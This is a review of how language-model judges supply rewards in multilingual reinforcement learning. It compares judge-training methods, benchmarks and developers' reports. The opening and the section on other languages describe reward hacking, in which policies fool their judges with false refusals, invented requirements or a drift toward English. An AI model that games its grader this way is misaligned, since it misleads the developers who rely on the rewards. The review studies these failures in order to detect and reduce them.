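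*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 training steps, on questions unlike those used in training. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the policy is adapting to its judge. This would expose a policy that fools only the training judge, but the Llama policies that wrote false refusals and invented requirements also did well with GPT-4.1, which was not part of the training set-up. Someone therefore also has to read a sample of the answers, which for Yoruba or Telugu means finding people who know the language.

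### What this suggests for other languages

No one appears to have published an experiment that repeats these tests in several languages. The closest work addresses related problems. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) examines a rule-based checker in several languages and finds that it errs mostly by rejecting correct answers, whereas a policy would exploit its acceptance of wrong ones. *Mending the Holes* (2026) addresses reward hacking in multilingual translation and uses a judge to evaluate the translations. In the mixed Thai, English and Chinese traces from the reproduction of M-Thinker, the weakness was at least partly in the language detector. What follows is therefore inference from the English experiments.

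Lyu's policies exploited their judges only on questions that the policies rarely solved, and Wang's policies exploited the least accurate judges the most. Both conditions are common in low-resource languages, where policies and judges tend to be weaker.

The rubric experiments also suggest that a policy finds a judge's flaw early if the feature the judge favors accompanies good answers early in training, as blessings and particular words did more than self-praise. If a policy solves more problems when it reasons in English, then English text accompanies good answers in the same way, and the policy would find a judge's preference for English early.

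However, weak judges can be too strict instead of too lenient, and most of those that Zhao and colleagues tested accepted the Japanese and Spanish words less often than the English one. SP3F and M-Thinker also combined their judges with a program that checked the final answer. In M-Thinker, this check meant that a fluent but wrong solution earned no reward.

Training in many languages at once may also slow the discovery of a flaw that exists in only one of them. Suppose a policy writes only a stock opening in 2% of its Swahili answers, and the judge accepts half of these. If all 256 answers in a step are in Swahili, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2.6, which is above the lowest level at which exploitation occurred in Lyu's main runs (1.9). If Swahili is one of 16 equally common languages, only 16 answers per step are in Swahili and the exposure falls to 0.16, whereas a flaw that works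 equally often in all 16 languages would still have an exposure of 2.6.

Developers could measure this before training. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 answers for each set of questions, about 5% of the number in one training run, to estimate how often their policy wrote each pattern. For maths, where a program can identify the wrong answers, developers could run the same test in every training language. In Swahili, for example, it would show which wrong answers the judge accepts and how often the policy already writes them.

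## Attempts to make judges more reliable across languages

Researchers have tried to reduce judges' errors outside English by training the judges on more languages, removing a known bias, combining several verdicts, or letting the judge reason before it answers. They mostly measured the results on fixed sets of answers, and gains there may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues trained a judge that improved on a fixed set but then did worse as a source of rewards.

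### Two benchmarks for multilingual judges

Many of these studies report scores on M-RewardBench or MM-Eval. In both benchmarks, the judge gets a request and two answers, one known to be better. The score is how often the judge picks the better answer, so guessing would score 50%.

M-RewardBench consists of translated requests and answers from RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 English items on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. It covers 23 languages, none of them African. MM-Eval has about 5,000 items in 18 languages, including Swahili, with answers generated directly in each language. One part tests whether a judge notices when an answer wrongly mixes languages, as the reproduced M-Thinker traces did. It is unclear how much of MM-Eval is originally non-English. *M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes it as mostly the work of native speakers, but *MENLO* lists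 its prompts as translated.

When a policy's reward is its share of wins, raising the judge's accuracy from 75% to 85% increases the better answer's expected lead in reward over the worse one from 0.5 to 0.7. A gain of one percentage point adds only 0.02. The lead in training is probably smaller, because a policy's answers to the same question are more alike than the answers in a benchmark.

A judge trained on machine translations may score well on translated benchmarks because it has learned to process that kind of text, and still do badly on text by native speakers. M-RewardBench also can't show whether a judge prefers translated-sounding text, since both answers in each pair are translations.

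### M-Prometheus: translated or original training data

Pombal and colleagues trained judges with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write requests in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, answers meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5, and an explanation of each score in English. They call this data "native" because Claude wrote the requests and answers directly in each language, but no native speakers wrote it. They added graded translations to the training data.

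To find out which data helped, they trained one 7-billion-parameter judge on English data alone and others on English data with different additions. Besides the benchmarks, they used a test closer to training, in which a small model wrote 30 answers to each request in French, Chinese and Hindi, and the judge picked the best. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, graded the chosen answers, and the researchers converted its grades into an expected win rate over the small model's ordinary answers. A win rate of 50% means that the judge's choices were no better than those ordinary answers.

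| Data added to the English set | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | Win rate of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 78.2% | 61.4% |
| Translated, 3 languages | 62.8% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Written directly, 3 languages | 64.8% | 76.9% | 68.7% |
| Written directly, 5 languages | 66.2% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Graded translations | 67.5% | 78.0% | 59.7% |

Training data written directly in each language beat translated data on every measure except M-RewardBench, the translated benchmark. Pombal and colleagues suspect that an earlier judge, Hercule, seemed to benefit from translated training data because its developers also tested it on translated data. The table also shows that a benchmark can be a poor predictor of a judge's usefulness. Training on graded translations gave the highest MM-Eval score, mostly by teaching the judge to notice mixed languages, but the lowest win rate.

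The final 14-billion-parameter judge scored 77.3% on MM-Eval, compared with 68.2% for the Qwen model it started from and 71.9% for GPT-4o. On M-RewardBench it scored slightly below its starting model (79.5% against 80.8%). Pombal and colleagues did not train a policy with the judge. Picking the best of 30 answers can favour answers that the judge overrates, but the model that writes the answers never learns from the verdicts.

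### mR3: 72 languages and the language of the judge's reasoning

*MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages, covering chat, general knowledge, maths, code and safety. The judges learned to imitate the reasoning and verdicts of the much larger gpt-oss-120b.

The researchers also tested which language a judge should work in. They compared three arrangements:

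- The instructions, the rubric and the judge's reasoning are all in English.
- The instructions and rubric are in the language of the answer, and the reasoning is in English.
- Everything is in the language of the answer.

They kept only training examples that gpt-oss-120b graded correctly in all three arrangements, so that the training sets would differ in language but not in content. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes the examples that gpt-oss-120b gets wrong in the target language, which may be the ones that would teach a new judge the most.

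Judges that worked entirely in English were the most accurate, before and after training. Those that worked entirely in the target language were the least accurate but improved the most, and after training they were more accurate than the untrained models working in English. A developer who wants verdicts that Thai speakers can check therefore still gives up some accuracy, but less than before training.

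The 14-billion-parameter judge slightly outscored its teacher, gpt-oss-120b, on M-RewardBench (89.2% against 89.1%) and MM-Eval (86.1% against 85.0%). It was about one point behind on tests of maths, regional knowledge and safety. Most of its ability came from Qwen3-14B, the model it started from, which already scored 88.5% on M-RewardBench and 84.3% on MM-Eval. The 4-billion-parameter version gained more from training, about three points on each of these two benchmarks.

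Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated the judges' target-language reasoning on a scale from 1 to 3. mR3 scored 2.78 for factual correctness and 2.67 for logic, compared with 2.06 and 2.05 for Qwen3-14B. There were fewer than two raters per language on average, so these scores provide little evidence about any single language. They also measure the quality of the reasoning, not how often native speakers would agree with the verdicts.

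Anugraha and colleagues then used mR3 to train a policy by direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, a judge sorts answers into better and worse ones before training, and the policy learns to make the better ones more likely. The judge doesn't grade new answers as the policy changes, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit the judge's flaws than in GRPO. The policy was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the comparison judge was Nemotron-Multilingual, which has 49 billion parameters.

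| Test | Before training | Trained with Nemotron | Trained with mR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional knowledge, 44 languages | 65.0% | 66.1% | 68.8% |
| Olympiad maths, 38 languages | 40.2% | 42.4% | 44.0% |
| AIME competition maths, 55 languages | 60.8% | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| Easier maths, 55 languages | 90.5% | 90.5% | 92.1% |
| General requests, 23 languages (win rate) | 39.1% | 47.0% | 45.2% |

The first four tests have known answers, so the gains on them don't depend on another judge's verdicts. This is good evidence that a multilingual judge's verdicts can improve a policy's reasoning in many languages. The researchers did not train a policy with the original Qwen3-14B as the judge, so the results don't show what the judge's multilingual training contributed.

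### A judge trained on native speakers' ratings

*M-Prometheus* and *MR3* took their training verdicts mainly from other models, while *MENLO* used about 81,000 ratings by people from the regions where its 47 language varieties are spoken. Even before training, judges did better when they scored two answers side by side. GPT-4.1 matched people's verdict (one answer better, or a tie) in 42% of cases when it scored the answers separately and in 59% when it saw them together. Seven other models improved by 10 to 18 points. Adding a detailed rubric to the side-by-side comparison gained only about one more point.

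One experiment used a Qwen3-4B judge trained on these ratings to reward another copy of Qwen3-4B, the policy. Model judges rated the policy's improvement 0.6 points higher than people did. The policy may have been starting to adapt to its judge, or model judges may give more generous scores than people. The ratings covered fluency, tone and local knowledge, so the experiment provides little evidence about rewards for reasoning.

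### What tuning adds in Basque

In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) used English, Spanish and Basque to test how the language of a judge's training data affects its grades. Basque is unrelated to any other living language and has relatively little text for training models. The researchers translated 100,000 graded English examples into Spanish and Basque and tuned three models with 8 billion parameters: an ordinary Llama model, a Llama model trained for reasoning, and Latxa, a Llama model adapted to Basque.

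The table shows the average correlation between the judges' scores and the gold scores on RECON, a set of 500 items. GPT-4o wrote each answer to deserve a particular score, and that intended score is the gold score.

| Language of the judge's training data | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
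| Basque | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| All three | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

A developer who tested only in English would choose the judge tuned on English, which is the worst of the tuned judges in Basque. Training on all three languages lowers accuracy in English somewhat but gives nearly equal results in each.

The choice of starting model also matters. Latxa tuned only on English examples reached 0.76 in Basque, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary Llama tuned on Basque examples. Tuned on all three languages, Latxa reached 0.84 in English, 0.82 in Spanish and 0.81 in Basque. The paper also reports lower scores for what appears to be the same judge, 0.72 in Spanish and 0.74 in Basque, so Latxa's advantage may be smaller. Pombal and colleagues found that starting models with more non-English text in their training did not always make better judges, but those models also differed in other ways. Latxa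 is a modified Llama, so comparing it with the ordinary Llama shows more clearly what proficiency in Basque adds.

Zubiaga and colleagues also found that judges graded RECON more accurately when the rubric stayed in English and only the request and answer were in the target language. This agrees with the results for mR3 and means developers don't need to translate rubrics.

RECON resembles the training data closely, however, because both came from the same procedure. On FLASK, a set of 2,000 answers scored by people, the benefit of tuning disappeared for the larger judge. The table gives correlations for the 70-billion-parameter version of Latxa before and after tuning on all three languages:

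| Language | RECON | FLASK |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.59 → 0.44 |
| Spanish | 0.71 → 0.86 | 0.48 → 0.35 |
| Basque | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.42 → 0.34 |

With each pass through the training data, the judge gave more answers the top score. It became slightly better at grading conciseness and readability but worse at grading logical and factual correctness, which matter more in a reward for reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter version improved on FLASK, from 0.21 to 0.31 in Basque, but stayed below the untuned large model. GPT-5.2, which the researchers did not tune, reached 0.61 in Basque. A developer without graded examples that resemble the policy's answers may therefore do better with a large untuned judge.

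### DIBJudge and the preference for translated text

More training data may not remove a judge's biases. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied one such bias, a preference for machine-translated over human-written text. They took human-written passages in 30 languages, machine-translated them into another language and back, and asked GPT-4o to choose between the two versions in both orders. They counted only the verdicts that didn't depend on the order. GPT-4o sometimes chose the machine-translated version in all kinds of languages, and did so most often in low-resource ones.

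A judge that favors translated-sounding text could affect training. SP3F's policy, for example, starts by imitating machine-translated solutions. If some answers in a group sound more translated than others, the judge would reinforce them, and the policy could drift toward Swahili that reads like English.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues found two features that went with the preference. GPT-4o tended to choose the version whose internal representation in a language model was closer to that of English text, and the version that was easier to predict from its English translation. Their judge, DIBJudge, learns to ignore both. Its training minimizes a sum of four penalties:

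$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta L_{\text{compress}} + \gamma L_{\text{bias}} + \lambda L_{\text{disc}}$$

It works as follows:

1. Two small networks each turn the input into a set of numbers. One set is for grading, and the other is for collecting signs of translation.
2. The judge has to reach the right verdict from the grading set. $L_{\text{task}}$ is high when it fails.
3. $L_{\text{compress}}$ rises as the grading set carries more detail about the input, so training keeps only details that help with the verdict.
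4. $L_{\text{bias}}$ is high when the second set fails to capture the text's closeness to English and its predictability. This pushes those features into the second set.
5. $L_{\text{disc}}$ is high when the two sets are correlated, which discourages the grading set from keeping a copy of the same features.

After training, the judge uses only the grading set. The weights $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ determine how much each penalty counts. When the researchers tested each of the three added penalties alone, $L_{\text{disc}}$ reduced the bias most.

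DIBJudge was trained on the same examples as mR3, so comparing them gives a fair idea of what the new method adds. With 8 billion parameters, DIBJudge scored 91.4% on M-RewardBench and 87.5% on MM-Eval, while mR3 scored 88.6% and 85.3%. It reduced the bias by an average of 56% to 80% relative to ordinary tuning on three sets of texts. It also showed less preference for longer answers and for its own writing, although its training didn't target either.

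The size of the reduction is uncertain, because the paper gives bias scores of 0.083, 0.031 and 0.147 for the full method in different experiments. The bias score is also a flawed measure, because a judge that always chose human-written text would get a perfect zero even if it ignored quality. $L_{\text{disc}}$ removes only linear correlations, so some signs of translation could remain in the grading set, where a policy might learn to exploit them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues do not report training a policy with DIBJudge.

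### Votes among models

Combining verdicts requires no new training. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 90% of the time:

$$a^3 + 3a^2(1-a) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

If the judges all make the same mistakes, a majority vote is no more accurate than a single judge. A vote can also be less accurate than the best judge. For example, if three judges have accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time.

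Fu and Liu had Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Aya-Expanse-32B vote on whether answers were correct. The vote was meant to protect against accidentally choosing a bad judge, so they compared its consistency across languages with that of the least consistent of the three. The table also includes the most consistent judge, and all figures are Fleiss' kappas.

| Task | Least consistent judge | Most consistent judge | Vote |
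|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Maths | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Translation | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Dialogue | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Summarization | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The vote beat the most consistent judge on two of the five tasks, but on none when the judges gave grades from 1 to 5. A vote is therefore useful mainly to a developer who doesn't know which judge is best for a task. The test contained only correct answers, so it can't show whether the vote was better at rejecting wrong ones.

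### Votes across languages and the self-evolving judge

A single judge can also grade translations of the same answer, with the final verdict decided by a vote among its grades. When Fu and Lu tested this with Qwen-2.5-7B, voting was about one point more accurate than the ordinary judge on story endings, reading comprehension and exam questions. But accuracy fell from 59% to 49% on XCOPA, a test of cause and effect in 11 languages, and from 67% to 50% on Wino-X, a test of what a pronoun refers to.

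Half of the proposed answers in these tests were right, so the votes did no better than guessing. Fu and Lu conclude that the separate verdicts are too noisy for a simple vote. But random noise alone can't explain the drop, because a majority vote of three voters that are each right 59% of the time and make independent mistakes would be right 63% of the time. The voters must have tended to make the same mistakes, or some must have been much worse than others.

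To see how this can happen, suppose half the answers are correct, and a judge is right about 80% of them in Italian but accepts every answer in Quechua and Haitian Creole because it understands too little to find fault. Its average accuracy over the three languages is (80 + 50 + 50)/3 = 60%. But Quechua and Haitian Creole always form the majority, so the vote accepts every answer and is right only 50% of the time. Translation could make this worse, because the judge translated the answers itself and a 7-billion-parameter model may write poor Quechua. Fu and Lu did not test this explanation.

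They did find that the right verdict was often present among the outvoted ones. The share of items that the judge got right in at least one language kept rising as they added languages, and it rose more than when the judge graded the same text repeatedly in one language. This measure is generous, since a judge that guessed would also be right at least once if it guessed often enough. But it suggested that disagreements between languages contain useful information, and Fu and Lu built a "self-evolving" judge to use it:

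1. The judge translates the question and answer into four languages.
2. It grades each version separately and gives a short reason.
3. A program calculates the share of language pairs with the same verdict. If this exceeds 0.8, the process stops.
4. Otherwise, the judge sees all the verdicts and reasons and grades each version again, for up to three rounds.

With four versions, a three-to-one split gives an agreement of only 0.5, so the process stops early only when the verdicts are unanimous. Here is how accuracy changed with Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with a judge that reconsidered its verdict in one language only:

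| Test | Ordinary judge | Reconsidering in one language | Self-evolving judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 58.6% | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| Wino-X | 67.0% | 68.8% | 72.9% |
| Story endings | 74.5% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
| Reading comprehension | 62.5% | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| Exam questions | 56.2% | 58.5% | 60.3% |

Part of the gain came from reconsidering, but the other languages added more. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also improved by two to three points on the two tests that Fu and Lu gave them. An argument can correct errors that a vote would not, because a single good reason in Italian may lead the judge to change three wrong verdicts. In one example from XCOPA, the judge first judged in Chinese that a caller put on hold would not wait on the line. It changed its verdict after being shown its own explanation from the Turkish version.

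After the third round, the verdicts became more consistent across languages but less accurate, so a developer who tuned such a judge for consistency alone would make it worse.

The method would require a lot of computation in reinforcement learning. Three rounds of grading in four languages take at least 12 verdicts and 4 translations per answer, or 128 model calls for a group of eight answers, compared with 56 for SP3F's pairwise comparisons. The test items were also short. To judge reasoning, the model would have to translate whole traces without correcting mistakes or adding new ones. Fu and Lu suggest reducing the computation by training a judge on the final verdicts, but they did not try it.

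### Reasoning before the verdict

Many recent models can either write out their reasoning before they answer or skip it to save time. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares the two modes with Qwen3-4B as the judge, on a random fifth of M-RewardBench.

| Category | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.0% | 93.9% |
| Difficult chat | 56.5% | 67.3% |
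| Safety | 78.6% | 83.0% |
| Reasoning | 73.3% | 93.6% |
| Average | 75.6% | 84.5% |

Reasoning raised the judge's accuracy in all 23 languages, from a gain of 5 points in simplified Chinese to 13 in Persian. On the English benchmark, it took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computing power. Showing the judge seven graded examples instead took 7 to 9 times as much and helped less overall. Safety was the only category in which a rubric worked better than reasoning.

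Having the judge reason before it grades improves benchmark scores more for the effort than any other remedy here, but it depends on a capable model. The smallest judge in the study, with 0.6 billion parameters, still scored below 50% on difficult chat and safety in English when it reasoned. A judge that grades ordinary Persian answers better after reasoning may also still be open to exploitation, as the reasoning judges in Huang's and Liu's English experiments were.

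### English reward models in other languages

A developer could also avoid multilingual training data and rely on what the judge learned in English. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, tested this with reward models that output only a score. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters on 86,000 pairs of better and worse English answers. They trained other copies on machine translations of the same pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese, and tested both kinds on RewardBench translated into the target language.

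| Target language | Llama: trained on translations | Llama: trained on English | Qwen: trained on translations | Qwen: trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

The advantage of training on English rather than translations was largest on reasoning. On Chinese reasoning, the Llama model trained on English scored 79.3%, while the one trained on translations scored 52.6%, barely above chance. On ordinary Chinese chat, the model trained on translations did better, scoring 68.7% compared with 54.7% for the one trained on English.

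Hong and colleagues attribute the overall result to how training changes a model's internal representations. Training on English changed them least, while training on Korean made the representations of different languages more alike, which may have erased useful distinctions. But the study compared original English data only with machine translations, so errors in the translated maths and code could also explain why the models trained on translations did so badly at reasoning.

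In the Basque study, by contrast, judges tuned on translated Basque examples graded Basque better than judges tuned on English ones. Both results may be right. The models that Hong and colleagues used already handled Spanish or Korean fairly well, so English examples could teach them what makes a good answer, whereas a model that reads Basque badly also has to learn the language. The judges tuned on Basque also had an advantage because the test resembled their training data.

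To see whether the better scores helped a policy, Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO in each language. The English reward model led to better policies than the translated ones in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and tied with them in Chinese. Training raised the policy's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo by up to 9.3 points. Another language model decided the winners, so this is weaker evidence than mR3's gains on maths problems with known answers.

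### Costs, gains and evidence from training

Showing the judge an English solution, as SP3F did, remains the remedy tested most directly in multilingual reinforcement learning, and its average gain was about one point. None of the studies above measured exposure, so their benchmark scores don't show which of a judge's remaining errors a policy would find first.

| Remedy | Main cost | Tested gain | Evidence from training a policy |
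|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus (14B) | New training data in five languages | MM-Eval 68.2% → 77.3%; M-RewardBench 80.8% → 79.5% | None; a judge of this kind chose better answers from 30 candidates |
| mR3 (14B) | 100,000 graded examples from a larger model | MM-Eval 84.3% → 86.1%; M-RewardBench 88.5% → 89.2% | DPO improved maths and knowledge in many languages; no comparison with the untrained judge |
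| Training on native speakers' ratings | About 81,000 human ratings | Agreement close to that between people in 47 language varieties | Used as a reward model for writing quality; model judges overstated the gain |
| Basque-adapted judge (8B) | A model adapted to the language and translated examples | Correlation in Basque of 0.74 to 0.81, against an average of 0.64 for judges tuned on English | None |
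| DIBJudge (8B) | More complex training | M-RewardBench 91.4%, against 88.6% for mR3 | None |
| Vote among three models | Three verdicts per answer | More consistent than the best single judge on 2 of 5 tasks | None |
| Self-evolving judge | At least 12 verdicts and 4 translations when all rounds run | 1 to 6 points on five tests | None |
| Reasoning before the verdict (4B) | 1.5 to 2.5 times the computing power | M-RewardBench 75.6% → 84.5% | English only; policies exploited some judges that reasoned |
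| English reward model (3B) | English training pairs only | 3 to 6 points over training on translations | DPO in four languages, graded by another language model |

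## What developers report about judge rewards in released models

Four Chinese companies, StepFun, DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, have described how they used judges to supply rewards for models they released. All four used programs to check answers where they could, and judges for much of the rest. Developers' reports are good evidence of what they did but weak evidence that the judges were reliable, because developers choose which experiments to publish and outsiders can rarely repeat the training.

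### Step 3.5 Flash: maths and science

StepFun gives the most detailed account in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes a model with 196 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, programs checked the model's code, its answers to logic puzzles and whether it followed explicit instructions. For maths and science, the judge was gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, which Liu and colleagues used as their gold standard.

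The judge received the question, the policy's solution and the correct answer. StepFun's instructions, originally in Chinese, told it to proceed roughly as follows:

1. Reject a solution that is incomplete, repeats itself or has no clear final answer.
2. Compare the final answer with the correct one, and reject it if the two are not equivalent. Ignore differences due to rounding.
3. Check every reasoning step, and reject the solution if any step contains an error or a contradiction.
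4. Check that the solution answers every part of the question and uses any format that the question requires.

StepFun's judge should reject a Swahili solution to the egg question if it reaches 1,500 through a false step. The judge that Su and colleagues used would have accepted that solution, because it was given only the last line. Both judges should accept a solution worked out in English, since StepFun's instructions contain no rule about language and the other judge would not see the working.

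Checking every step also gives the judge more chances to reject a correct solution. Suppose it wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps in English and 5% in Swahili, and these errors are independent. It would accept about 90% of correct ten-step solutions in English but about 60% in Swahili.

StepFun compared the judge with a standard program for checking maths answers, in runs of 450 training steps on an internal model. Training with the judge gave results 2.0% better on average. The comparison doesn't break results down by language, and it can't show whether the gain came from checking the reasoning or from recognizing correct answers in unusual formats.

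Reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 3.4 points on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but the training judge, gpt-oss-120b, also graded this final test. The model also gained 6.1 points on programming contest problems, which were graded with test cases. That gain is more reliable, but it is little evidence of how well the judge works, because programs also supplied the rewards for code during training.

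### Step 3.5 Flash: open-ended requests

For requests without a correct answer, StepFun trained its own pairwise judge. The judge compares each response with a fixed reference response, reasons about the two, and gives a confidence score for the policy's response. StepFun converts this score into a win rate with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning differences in strength into probabilities. If $s$ is the judge's score for the response relative to the reference, the usual formula is

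$$P(\text{response wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A confidence score of 0 converts to a win rate of 50%, and a score of 1 converts to 73%. StepFun subtracts a length penalty from the score before converting it, so a penalty of 0.5 would lower the 73% to 62%.

A fixed reference reduces the number of comparisons. StepFun used 512 requests per step with eight responses each, which requires 4,096 comparisons. Comparing each request's eight responses with one another in both orders, as SP3F did, would take 28,672. With a fixed reference, a response's win rate also doesn't depend on which other responses the policy generated, and the judge's preferences can't form a cycle among the responses.

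However, a strong reference can shrink the reward gap between weak responses. Two responses with scores of 0 and 1 get rewards of 0.50 and 0.73. If the policy writes poor Swahili and the scores are −4 and −3, the rewards are 0.02 and 0.05, although the scores still differ by one point. GRPO would magnify this small gap by dividing by the spread of the group's rewards. StepFun's algorithm instead subtracts a reward predicted by a separate model, so the policy could learn slowly in the languages where it most needs to improve.

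### The second judge

StepFun trained its pairwise judge with reinforcement learning on pairs of responses with a known preference. A judge can pick the better response for a bad reason, such as misreading the other one. StepFun therefore added MetaRM, a second model that reads the judge's reasoning and lowers the judge's reward when it reaches a correct preference through flawed logic. MetaRM is used to train the judge, so it affects the policy only indirectly.

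In a comparison over 200 training steps, the judge trained with MetaRM did better than the ordinary one by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. StepFun's description of the reward system doesn't name the benchmarks or their languages, or make clear whether StepFun tested the judge itself or a policy trained with it.

The idea addresses Huang and colleagues' suspicion that a confident claim in an answer can steer a judge's reasoning. But MetaRM is also a language model. If the judge misinterprets a Yoruba proverb and the rest of its reasoning is consistent with that mistake, MetaRM can detect the error only if it interprets the proverb correctly.

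StepFun used a third kind of judge for long research reports. It marked each criterion in a rubric as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. The "partly satisfied" verdicts often disagreed with experts' preferences, so StepFun reduced the three verdicts to two and found that the policy learned faster. StepFun evidently compared at least some verdicts with human opinion, but it reports no agreement rate.

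StepFun does publish error rates for a different grader, its test cases for the programming contest problems. These passed all the submissions that the contest had accepted and rejected 92.45% of those that had failed, which gives a true-positive rate of 100%, a false-positive rate of 7.55% and a $J$ of 0.92. The same two rates for the maths judge, in each language, would be much better evidence of its reliability than an average gain on benchmarks.

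### DeepSeek-V4: a policy that judges itself

For its first reasoning model, DeepSeek avoided learned graders for reasoning and trained a separate scoring model for general helpfulness. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it still uses programs and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it replaced the scoring model with the policy itself, which grades answers against a rubric. Reinforcement learning trains the policy both to answer and to grade, with a small set of human annotations.

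Training the judge alongside the policy could help with a problem seen in the experiments on exploitation, where the judge stayed fixed while the policy changed. But the two share one set of weights, so they could also drift together. If the policy misinterprets a Swahili idiom in a request for advice, the judge will probably misinterpret it too and accept the answer. DeepSeek calls the scoring "highly robust", but its description of the judge gives no measurements to support this and doesn't mention languages.

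Yin's translation test provides some outside evidence. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller of the two released models, was the most accurate of the four judges in both English and Chinese. However, Yin tested the finished model, whereas DeepSeek used judges earlier, while training more than ten specialist models for different subjects.

DeepSeek then combined the specialists by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. The new model, $\pi_\theta$, writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next word toward those of the specialists $\pi_{E_i}$:

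$$L = \sum_i w_i\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and the weight $w_i$ sets how much each specialist counts. No judge supplies a reward at this stage, so the new model isn't rewarded for finding new ways to exploit a judge's errors. But it can pick up habits that the specialists learned from their judges' errors. For example, if a specialist learned to switch to English because its judge gave English answers higher scores, the new model would learn to do the same.

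### Reference answers in Qwen3 and MiniMax-M1

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three kinds of reward that Alibaba used in the last stage of training. Rule-based programs checked whether responses followed format requirements and explicit instructions, and Alibaba credited well-designed rules with preventing reward hacking. For requests with a reference answer, an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored the response against that answer. Alibaba wanted this judge to accept correct answers that a strict rule would reject. For other requests, Alibaba trained a scoring model on human preferences.

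Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B often accepted empty answers, even when given a reference answer. Alibaba used this judge for Qwen3 with its own prompts and tasks, so the finding doesn't show that Qwen3 exploited the weakness. Still, a leading developer chose a judge with a serious flaw that an ordinary accuracy test could miss. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) refers to a Qwen3.8 model from August 2026, so Alibaba may have changed its methods since Qwen3.

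*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a more direct check of the judge. MiniMax had people grade a set of answers to questions with known solutions, focusing on answers that a rule-based checker had misgraded, and used this set as a benchmark for its judge. A judge is only worth using if it does better than a rule on such answers. Because they are difficult, a judge will score lower on them than on ordinary answers, so its results can't be compared directly with agreement rates from random samples.

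For open-ended requests, MiniMax's judge compares each response with a reference and gives −1 if it is worse, 0 if it is similar and 1 if it is better. If all eight responses to a Swahili request are worse than the reference, they all get −1, and a method like GRPO learns nothing from them. StepFun's win rates would preserve small differences between the responses. MiniMax reduces the problem by using a Swiss-system tournament, in which candidates with similar records meet in each round, to find the most suitable reference answer for each request.

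### What the reports disclose about languages

StepFun gives a reward of zero to open-ended responses with "language inconsistencies". Other responses receive a win rate above zero, so higher quality can't make up for an inconsistency. This is stricter than the small language bonus that Mistral used for Magistral. But StepFun's description of the reward doesn't define an inconsistency or explain how the company detects one. The rule might cover only responses that mix languages, in which case a Thai request answered entirely in English could still earn a high reward. StepFun describes the rule only for open-ended requests, and the instructions for the maths judge contain no similar rule.

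StepFun also tried to remove mixed language before this stage. It filtered unnatural mixtures out of the examples that the model first learned to imitate, and when it combined its own specialist models, it discarded answers that mixed languages. If the policy rarely mixes languages when reinforcement learning begins, it has fewer chances to be rewarded for mixing them.

*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's models for images and text, explains why reinforcement learning alone is an inefficient way to remove the remaining cases of language mixing. Mixing is so rare in ordinary training that the policy is seldom penalized for it. If one response in 1,000 mixes languages, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses contain an example. The policy would learn more from the penalty if developers chose requests that tend to trigger mixing.

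A model's support for a language doesn't show that the judge used in its training can grade answers in that language. Qwen advertises support for 201 languages and dialects in its Qwen3.5 model card, whereas the largest set of human ratings discussed earlier, in *MENLO*, covers 47 language varieties. DeepSeek reports that the base version of its larger V4 model scored 84.4% on MGSM, the translated school maths problems, and 90.3% on MMMLU, the translated exam questions. Those scores don't show how well the judge works, because the base model had not yet been trained with a judge's rewards.

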